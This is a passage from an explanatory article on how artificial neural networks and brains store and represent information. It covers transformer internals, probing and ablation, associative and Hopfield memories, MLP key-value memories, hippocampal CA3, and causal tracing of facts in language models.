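# How information is stored and represented in artificial neural networks and in brains

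## What it means to store and to represent information

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training on examples sets those strengths, after which the program can recognise images, translate, or write. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks of this kind with billions of adjustable numbers. Brains also learn by changing connections, between nerve cells, and the designers of the first artificial networks borrowed the idea from them. Both raise the questions of where the system keeps what it has learned and what form information takes while the system is using it.

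### One fact, two systems

Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France, though hardly any of them are thinking about it now. Their brains differ in some lasting way from the brain of someone who never learned it. This difference is an example of storage, a lasting physical or numerical change that lets past experience affect later behaviour. When someone asks one of these adults to name the capital of France, a pattern of nerve activity arises that carries the answer and leads to the spoken word. This pattern is a representation, which means activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses.

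A language model likewise stores information in its weights and represents it in its activations. The weights, or parameters, are numbers fixed by training, and each sets how strongly one unit influences another. They are saved in a file, which contains whatever makes the program continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", even while the file sits unused on a disk. When someone types the sentence, the program uses the weights to compute the activations, which are much more temporary. An activation is the value that a unit or a layer takes while the network processes one particular input.

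Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. The heat coming off a computer chip carries some information about what the chip is computing, but no later step of the computation uses it, so the heat represents nothing to the program. Heinen, Bierbrauer and colleagues (2023), in *Representational formats of human memory traces*, apply the same idea to memory by distinguishing the lasting trace from the representation that becomes active at recall. Neuroscientists do not fully agree on what "representation" means. In the survey reported in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, all but one of the researchers said it requires both something in the nervous system and something in the environment that it stands for. Beyond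 that, there were about as many definitions as replies, and one respondent wrote that "we don't know how the brain represents."

Storage and representation are also more clearly separated in artificial neural networks than in brains. Ordinary use of a trained language model doesn't change its weights, but in a brain, the activity that represents a thought can change the connections it passes through.

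### Inside an artificial network

A single artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative totals with zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the inputs (1, 0) give an activation of 1.5, and the inputs (0, 1) give 0. The weights stay the same from one input to the next while the activation changes.

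Nearly all current language models arrange such units in a design called the transformer. The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, a list of numbers, which is the starting point for the computation at that token's position in the text.

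From there the network works on a running vector at every position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one block of a transformer, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where $h$ holds the running vectors at all positions. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus everything that the layers so far have written. *Tracr* (2023) describes it as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones, though it is memory only for as long as the computation lasts.

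The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for an attention layer, which moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the running vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may draw on, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. It then adds the result to the running vector at the query's position. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat", whose vector may start with traits of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment and lose the animal traits if "baseball" came earlier. In "The capital of France is", the prediction has to come from the vector at "is", which at first contains no information about France but can receive it through attention.

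An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$$

in which $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of weights. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one artificial neuron of the kind above, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the vector that this neuron adds to the stream when it is active. Many recent models use a variant with a third table. By Barez and colleagues' account, attention layers mostly route and combine information, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

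After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares this forecast with the token that really came next in some existing text. The error is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The training program calculates how $L$ would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

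$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This method is gradient descent, and $\eta$ is the step size. Engineers don't choose where the network stores a fact such as the name of the French capital. Training on a passage that mentions the capital slightly changes a vast number of weights at once, and training on passages about cookery and tax law changes many of the same weights.

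### Nerve cells, synapses and learning

A nerve cell collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If their combined effect is strong enough, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to other cells. One cell influences another through a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical, and the receiving cell responds by becoming more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely to fire (an inhibitory one).

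Textbooks often equate the strength of a synapse with a weight and the firing rate of a cell with an activation. The comparison is useful, but the artificial unit drastically simplifies the neuron. Signals arriving far out on a dendrite reach the cell body weaker and later than those arriving close by, and the branches can produce local spikes, so the order and timing of inputs matter. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the behaviour of one pyramidal cell, a main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. When the contribution of one type of receptor was removed, a single layer was enough.

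Many excitatory synapses are on dendritic spines, small protrusions whose size correlates with the strength of the connection. A typical excitatory cell in the cortex or hippocampus has tens of thousands of these spines. In *What is memory?* (2016), a forum by Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, the neurobiologist Tobias Bonhoeffer estimates that the brain has 10,000 to 100,000 times as many synapses as nerve cells. That ratio is one reason to look for stored information in synapses rather than in whole cells.

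The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the best-known account of how the brain stores information in the connections between its cells in 1949. He suggested that when one cell helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger, and that cells that are often active together become linked into groups he called cell assemblies. In a simplified example, a pupil hears "France" and "Paris" together, the cells that respond to each word are active at once, and the synapses between them strengthen. Later, hearing "France" alone activates the "Paris" cells. In the 1970s and 80s, physiologists found that patterns of activity can strengthen or weaken synapses for a long time, effects they call long-term potentiation and long-term depression. Poo describes a general consensus that such changes are a primary way the brain forms engrams, the lasting physical traces of particular memories.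 Experimenters can now tag and reactivate engrams in animals.

Hebb's rule uses only information available at the synapse, the activity of the two cells it joins, while gradient descent needs an error measured at the output and carried back through every layer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers still dispute whether brains do anything equivalent.

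Brains also divide the work of memory between regions in a way that transformers do not. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is central to forming new memories of events. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that these memories later pass to the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, for long-term storage, and many experimental and clinical studies support this idea. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays sequences of firing from recent experience in compressed form, which may be part of the transfer.

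### Local and distributed coding

Suppose a system has ten units, each either on or off. In local coding, each unit stands for one item, so the system can represent ten items, and an observer can identify an item from a single unit. In distributed coding, items correspond to patterns across all ten units, which gives 1,024 possible patterns, and each unit helps represent many items. Similarly, a distributed memory is stored in many connections that also serve other memories. Distributed coding can represent the same number of items with fewer units, but patterns that share units can interfere, and a change made for one item may disturb another.

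Neuroscientists jokingly call the extreme case of local representation a grandmother neuron, a cell that responds only when its owner sees or thinks of her grandmother. In 2005, Quiroga and co-workers recorded something close to this, a human cell that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. He and colleagues count this as a real case, alongside artificial units that respond to aeroplanes or to the sentiment of a text. That is a little generous, because the experimenters sampled only a few cells and showed a limited set of pictures, so they couldn't determine how many other cells respond to the actress or what else this one responds to.

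In both brains and artificial networks, single units often respond to a mixture of features. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and researchers who study the internals of artificial networks call it polysemanticity. Theorists of the brain tend to stress that populations of such cells are flexible and expressive, while researchers who want to label each unit of a network tend to find mixed responses a nuisance. Ritchie and colleagues describe a population code as one in which each cell responds to a range of inputs and only the joint response identifies the input. Similarly, in some early word vectors from language models, roughly the same direction leads from any country to its capital, and no single number in the vector represents the relation "capital of".

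### Reading, removing, inserting

Three kinds of experiment supply most of the evidence about representation and storage in both fields, and they support different conclusions.

Researchers can try to read a variable from activity. For a language model, they might feed in sentences about a hundred countries and record the running vector $h$ at each country's name. They then fit a simple model, called a probe or decoder, that predicts from the vector whether the country lies in Europe. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where the researchers fit $W$ and $b$, and the function $g$ turns the result into a label. They test the probe on countries that were not in its training data.

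In brain imaging, the same procedure is called multi-voxel pattern analysis. Ritchie and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people in a scanner look at stripes of two orientations. The scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen in many small blocks of tissue, or voxels. With $N$ voxels, each viewing gives a point in $N$-dimensional space. A linear classifier uses part of the data to look for a boundary between the two orientations, and its score on the rest shows whether it found one. A linear probe does the same with a network's units instead of voxels. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, give one definition that covers both methods and trace the technique to neuroscience, where it was in use by 2003; several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016.

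A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the system uses it. Ivanova and colleagues cite what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", in which a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the cells at the back of the eye, though nobody concludes from this that the eye recognises objects. Decoding accuracy is evidently also a poor guide to where the brain processes a feature. Decoders read the direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

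A very flexible probe may also compute the information itself rather than read it from the representation, or it may memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels is better evidence than the real-label score alone. Researchers often insist on linear probes because a later layer or brain region could plausibly perform such a simple readout. If a probe of either kind fails, that proves little, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot use.

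To find out whether a part matters, researchers remove it. Neurologists have long studied what people lose after brain damage, and experimenters can silence chosen cells in animals with light or disturb a patch of human cortex briefly with magnetic pulses. In an artificial network they can set a unit to zero, or delete a single direction $w$ that a probe has found:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

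The new vector has no component along $w$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the model now fails at questions about Europe, the deleted component contributed to the answers, but the failure doesn't show where the relevant processing happens. Ivanova and colleagues point out that deleting grammatical information from an early layer will harm performance even if the network only processes grammar several layers later. Damage can also be too general to be informative. This is why neuropsychologists value the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. An absence of harm is just as hard to interpret, because the system may hold the same information elsewhere or other parts may compensate.

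The remaining option is to insert a state. In activation patching, researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save the running vector at some layer and position. They then run the model on "The capital of Italy is", replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the inserted state was enough, in that context, to change the behaviour. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to the running vector, which is known as steering. The nearest equivalent in animals is to use light to switch on the cells that were active during learning. Present techniques mostly cannot replace one detailed pattern of brain activity with another.

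Insertion shows that a state can produce an effect, but He and colleagues stress that this does not make the state necessary, because the system may reach the same behaviour by another route. The inserted state may also be unlike any that occurs in normal operation. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use for the task. The evidence is most convincing when a probe locates a candidate state, removing it impairs the behaviour, and inserting it produces the behaviour where it would otherwise not occur.

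### Unequal access

All of this is far easier to do in an artificial network than in a brain. A model file lists every parameter, and anyone who has the file can copy it, rerun the same sentence with one parameter changed, record every activation, and undo the change. No one has measured all the synapses of a mammalian brain. Recordings of living brains cover only small samples of cells or averages over large groups of them, and the same cell can fire differently in two identical trials. Ethical rules also rightly limit experiments on people and animals. However, outsiders don't have the files for many commercial models and can only send them text and read the replies.

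A language model can be fully open to inspection without being fully understood. Keller and Eisenmann observe that its hardware and arithmetic are thoroughly understood, but it is hard to say what an individual parameter is for. Distributed storage is a large part of the reason, because if a weight helps store thousands of items, there may be no short description of what it does.

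## How one set of connections holds many associations

A single weight can help store thousands of items because changes to a connection add up, and a suitable input can retrieve one item from the total. The simplest memory of this kind is a table of weights that anyone can fill in and read with pencil and paper. The Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen described one in 1972 and called it a "correlation matrix memory".

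### Storing pairs by adding them

Suppose a network has to answer "France" with "Paris" and "Italy" with "Rome". Each country is a pattern of activity $k$, the key, and each capital is a pattern $v$, the value. To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key and write the products into a table, which mathematicians call the outer product $vk^\top$. To store $n$ pairs, add their tables together:

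$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

This is Hebb's rule in its barest form, since the connection from an input unit to an output unit changes by the product of their two activities. Recall consists of multiplying $W$ by a key. If all keys have length 1, the result is

$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ measures how much two keys overlap. When the key being looked up has a dot product of zero with every other stored key, the memory returns exactly the right value.

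Take four input units, with France as $(1,1,1,1)/2$ and Italy as $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$. Their overlap is $(1-1+1-1)/4 = 0$. With two output units, let Paris be $(1,1)$ and Rome $(1,-1)$. The sum of the two tables is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key for France gives $(1,1)$, and multiplying it by the key for Italy gives $(1,-1)$. Both pairs contributed to all eight weights. The 1 in the top left corner is 0.5 from France plus 0.5 from Italy. The 0 beside it is 0.5 from France minus 0.5 from Italy, so someone who looked only at that weight would probably conclude that the connection stored nothing.

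Suppose we now add Spain as $(1,1,1,-1)/2$, with Madrid as $(-1,1)$. Spain's key overlaps each of the other two by 0.5, so France now returns $v_1 + 0.5v_3$, which is $(0.5, 1.5)$. If the next stage picks the capital with the largest dot product, Paris still wins, with a score of 2 against 1 for Madrid. But Spain returns $(0,1)$, which scores 1 with both Madrid and Paris, so the scores no longer identify the right capital. Engineers call the unwanted contribution from other items crosstalk.

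### How crosstalk grows, and what damage does

In four dimensions, at most four keys can have no overlap with one another. In larger networks, random keys have almost none. If a key has $d$ entries, each $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random, the dot product of two keys is a sum of $d$ terms of size $1/d$ with random signs. Most of these terms cancel, leaving a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Recalling one of $n$ items picks up a contribution of this size from each of the other $n-1$. These also partly cancel, so the noise grows as $\sqrt{n/d}$ relative to the answer.

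When $n$ equals $d$, the noise vector is as long as the answer. This does less harm if the next stage only has to find the best match among known values, because the noise points in no particular direction and little of it falls along any one wrong value. With 1,000 units on each side and 10,000 random pairs, the noise is about three times as long as the right answer. It still changes the score of a typical wrong value by only about 0.1, while the right value scores about 1.

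*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer construction by Bietti and colleagues that relies on this near-orthogonality. A single weight matrix stores the log-probability of every token following every other token, as a weighted sum of outer products. Multiplying the matrix by one token's vector retrieves the log-probabilities of the tokens that could follow it.

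The same arithmetic explains why damage affects every item slightly. Setting a random fifth of the weights to zero removes about a fifth of the signal for each pair. The crosstalk also shrinks, by about a tenth, so the ratio of signal to noise falls by roughly 11 per cent for all items. In a lookup table with one row per item, losing a fifth of the rows deletes a fifth of the items and leaves the others intact. A distributed memory that is nearly full can still fail badly, because the signal for many items is already barely strong enough for recall and the damage may make them all unrecoverable at once.

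### The Hopfield network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield put the outer-product sum into a loop. Each pattern serves as both key and value, so the network can answer part of a pattern with the whole of it. Such a memory is autoassociative. It has $N$ units, each with a state $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and every unit connects to every other with weights

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu} \xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0$$

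where $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the state of unit $i$ in stored pattern $\mu$. To recall, set the units to the starting pattern and update them one at a time by the rule

$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

until none of them changes.

Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern and starts with 20 units in the wrong state. For each unit, 80 units push it towards its correct state and 20 push it away, so its input is about 0.6 times the correct state. Every input therefore has the right sign, and one pass repairs the pattern. If the network stores five patterns, crosstalk from the other four adds noise of about $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$, which rarely outweighs the signal of 0.6. As more units reach their correct states, the signal rises towards 1.

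Hopfield showed that the process has to stop by giving each state of the network an energy:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}s_is_j$$

Because the weight from $i$ to $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$, every flip that the update rule makes lowers $E$. The network has a finite number of states, so it eventually settles in one where no flip would lower $E$ further. Stored patterns lie at or near local minima of $E$, and a partial pattern starts at a higher energy. $E$ also has other local minima, including mixtures of three stored patterns, and the network sometimes settles in one of these instead.

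In 1985 the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated how many random patterns a large network can hold under this rule. The limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns in a network of 1,000 units. Just below it, a recalled pattern has about 1.6 per cent of its units wrong. Above it, the network no longer settles near any stored pattern, so adding one pattern too many can make all the earlier ones impossible to recall. The limit is much lower than the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example because a Hopfield network has no list of known values to match its output against, so each unit must reach the correct sign itself.

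### MLP layers as key-value memories

The MLP layer of a transformer has a similar form. Leaving out the constants, it can be written as a sum over its hidden neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is the matching column of $W_2$. Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$, the layer would multiply $h$ by $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, which is the matrix of the outer-product memory. The function removes some of the crosstalk by zeroing the contribution of any neuron whose key matches the input poorly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as the running vector has entries.

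Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what the keys respond to in a trained model, which can't be worked out from the algebra. Their paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer and 65,536 in all. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 text openings from the training data that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 65 to 80 per cent of the openings fitted one. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers generally responded to wording, and those in the upper layers to topics.

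The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers the two tokens matched for up to 3.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, so the values clearly hold some predictive information. In the lowest ten layers they almost never matched. Geva and colleagues suggest that those layers may use a different code from the model's output.

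A layer also sums the contributions of many neurons rather than using one neuron per fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons.

### How few weights are enough

Even when facts share neurons, the number of weights limits how many facts a network can store. If each of $F$ keys is paired with one of $V$ possible values, there are $V^F$ possible sets of facts. The weights need a different setting for each set, which takes $F\log_2V$ bits. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to $F\log V$. In experiments on trained language models, the number of weights needed grows at about this rate. Nichani and colleagues (2024) gave the best earlier method for writing such weights down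 directly, but its guarantee was weaker by a factor of $\log^{11}V$.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, closed that gap for well-separated values with a layer that works in two steps. It first turns each key into a short code, then uses a linear step to expand the code into a vector whose best match is the right value. The code can be short because a random projection to a few dimensions roughly preserves dot products, and the layer only has to get their ranking right. The code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values. The researchers build the layer without training, by choosing one matrix at random and solving linear equations for another. The layer has to be larger when the value vectors bunch together.

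This construction matches the best possible growth rate, but its constant factor is large. Networks trained by gradient descent stored the same facts with about one-twentieth as many parameters.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, replaced the equation-solving with a Hebbian sum. Two random matrices $A$ and $G$ turn each key into a list of features, $\phi(k) = (Ak)\odot(Gk)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The output matrix is then

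$$B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

This is the outer-product memory with $\phi(k)$ in place of $k$. The change helps because the overlap between two feature lists is approximately the square of the overlap between the keys, and squaring makes small overlaps much smaller. In the capitals example, exact squaring would reduce the overlap of 0.5 to 0.25. Spain would then return $(-0.5, 1)$, which scores 1.5 with Madrid and 0.5 with Paris, so they would no longer tie.

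For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the correct value beats every rival by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The 1 is the signal and the other term is the crosstalk. The margin stays positive as long as the number of weights, which is proportional to $md$, keeps pace with $F\log F$.

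They also prove that an MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian sum over its stored examples, after a correction for the correlations between features. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the identity is algebraic and holds for any weights if the examples are varied enough. It therefore doesn't show that gradient descent finds its solutions in a Hebbian way. Without the correction, the sum is close to the trained layer only to the extent that the features are uncorrelated. Even the most parameter-efficient version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the data by least squares, needed about six to ten times as many parameters as a trained network.

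Storing facts in an isolated layer is also easier than using them in a transformer, where attention delivers an imperfect copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues placed keys among meaningless tokens and found that even when a layer stored every fact correctly, the transformer gave wrong answers until the layer's margins were well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that packing more facts into a layer made it harder for the rest of the transformer to use. Both groups used synthetic facts and single-layer transformers, so it is still unclear how closely their constructions resemble the MLP layers of a large language model.

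### Moving facts into a table

Engineers have begun to give language models a separate component for facts. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) presented a layer with a huge number of trainable keys and values, only a handful of which are used for each input. Each key has two halves, so 1,000 options for each half give a million keys, and the search only has to compare the halves. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta, expanded an improved version to 128 billion memory parameters. Models with the layer outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice the computation, and the gains were largest on factual tasks.

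The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a more literal kind of table in its Engram module, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced. (The name comes from neuroscience, though the mechanism is quite different.) At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the module fetches those rows. The text alone determines which rows these are. Different phrases can land on the same row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so the module also computes a gate between 0 and 1:

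$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_Ke)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the fetched material, $h$ is the running vector, $\mathrm{norm}$ is a rescaling step and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the basic design, the module adds $\alpha W_Ve$ to the running vector after a small smoothing step. If the fetched material doesn't fit the context, the gate $\alpha$ stays close to 0, so the module adds little of it.

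Cheng and colleagues tested how many of a model's parameters should go in the table. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP layers and runs only a few of them for each token. Keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, they moved parameters from idle experts into the table. The error was lowest with 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters in the table and rose on either side. A 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher than a matched model without it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning test, where a table of phrases would seem less useful. The researchers attribute this to the early layers no longer having to piece together familiar names, which frees them for other work.

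In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the tables take up 40 per cent of the model file. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set them all to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's accuracy on questions about obscure people and things fell by 36.8 points, from about 52 per cent. Its answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. When they instead rounded the tables to roughly one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the most popular. The intact model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, while the model with rounded tables named Ellen Gilchrist. Chen and colleagues think the rest of the network can recover common facts on its own but not rare ones.

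This is good evidence that the model needs its tables, but it can't tell us much about models without them, because DeepSeek trained the network with the tables in place and there was less need for its other weights to store the same facts. The tables are also harder to interpret than an ordinary table, because each row contains a vector of learned numbers that several phrases may share.

### Area CA3 of the hippocampus

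CA3, a region of the hippocampus, is the usual candidate for a Hopfield-like memory in the brain. Its pyramidal cells form synapses with one another, and their output fibres spread through most of the region. Le Duigou, Simonnet and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the CA3 region of the hippocampus*, describe these connections as sparse but wide-ranging. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* sets out a theory that Edmund Rolls and others developed. In this theory, the recurrent synapses link the cells that are active during an event, so that part of the event can later reactivate the whole group.

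A rat has about 300,000 CA3 pyramidal cells. Each receives some 12,000 synapses from other CA3 cells, roughly 4,000 from the neighbouring cortex and 46 from the preceding stage of the hippocampus, so most of the network's input comes from the network itself. This fits the theory that CA3 stores an animal's memories in the manner of a Hopfield network. Experimenters have measured the recurrent wiring and shown that the synapses change with activity, but that CA3 stores memories this way is still a theory. The resemblance is also loose, because each CA3 cell connects to only a small minority of the others, and those cells may not connect back.

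Researchers used to wonder whether experience adds connections to an initially sparse CA3 or removes them from a dense one. In *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity in the hippocampal CA3*, Vargas-Barroso, Watson and colleagues (2026) recorded from up to eight cells at once in slices of mouse hippocampus. They made one cell fire and looked for a response in the others, testing 7,736 possible connections. After correcting for fibres cut by slicing, they estimated that 6.4 per cent of possible connections existed at seven to eight days of age, 2.8 per cent at around three weeks and 2.2 per cent at around seven weeks. These figures cover only connections within a slice. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* cites an earlier electron-microscope study by Sammons and colleagues that found a high rate of recurrent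 connection, so estimates of density may depend a good deal on the method.

The average length of the cells' output fibre near the cell body fell from 8.1 to 3.7 millimetres, while their dendrites grew longer and gained spines. Over the same weeks, the wiring became less random. Vargas-Barroso and colleagues counted small motifs, such as two cells that excite each other or both excite a third, and compared the counts with 10,000 simulated random networks. Only the oldest group had more motifs than chance would predict, and the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03). Individual connections also had less effect as the mice matured. In the youngest tissue, one cell could make another fire in about 10 per cent of connected pairs, compared with none of the 60 older pairs. The estimated number of simultaneous inputs needed to fire a cell rose from about 7 to about 25.

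The researchers suspect that experience causes the pruning, but they inferred this from the timing and didn't vary what the mice experienced. Peter Jonas, one of the researchers, describes the young network as a full slate, but he doesn't think its early connections are memories. In Live Science's *The brain's memory center doesn't start as a blank slate, study suggests*, he says they are more likely a by-product of development before birth.

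Vargas-Barroso and colleagues tested how these changes might affect memory by simulating 100,000 cells, about the number in CA3 on one side of a mouse's brain, with Hebbian storage of random patterns. Pruning alone, from 7 to 3 per cent random connectivity, reduced the number of patterns the model could recall, and at 2 per cent recall failed until the researchers added the motifs. Spreading the same number of connections more widely nearly doubled capacity, and so did requiring two or three active synapses to fire a cell instead of one. The researchers tested recall only in this simulation, because a slice of tissue has no behaviour to test.

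## Locating and editing facts in language models

Researchers have tested whether MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs by altering the internal states and weights of language models and checking how the answers change. Most of these experiments treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses activation patching to measure how much one internal state contributes to a correct answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it as a procedure that runs the model three times:

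1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a probability $P$. The researchers save the running vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*$.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but replace one vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. This gives a probability $P_r$.

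The total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the restored state is $P_r - P_*$. If restoring one clean vector among many corrupted ones makes the model predict "Seattle" again, that vector must carry much of the information about the subject needed for that prediction.

Meng and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Results from this 2019 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still follow the same procedure. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. An appendix to the paper gives the restored probability as 15.0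 per cent, which would make the gain about 6.5 points. Upper-layer states at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

The researchers then asked whether attention or MLP layers were responsible for the effect at the subject. Restoring the output of one attention or MLP layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8.7 points, which came from restoring one running vector that already contained the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. The weak effect of any single layer was an early sign that the answer builds up over several layers.

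In a further test, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at the subject's token in their corrupted state while restoring the running vector. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring it in higher layers kept most of its effect. This fits the idea that the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject into information about it, since the effect of a clean vector depended on those layers only when it was restored below them. Freezing the attention layers produced no such change.

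Individual cases vary a good deal around the average. In a sentence about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring states at "Electric" had little effect. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seems to have relied mainly on "Madame", so its answer looks more like a guess based on her title than a recalled fact about her.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, helped to establish a three-stage account of how a model completes such a sentence. Early attention layers gather the parts of the subject's name at its last token. MLP layers then add many of the subject's attributes to the running vector there, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Finally, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention at that position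 extracts the attribute that fits. This account would explain why the subject's last token matters so much, because it is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. The stages may be less separate, however. Later researchers cite *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) for the finding that, if the relation comes after the subject, a model can also retrieve attributes at the relation's words and at the final token.

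### Rewriting one association

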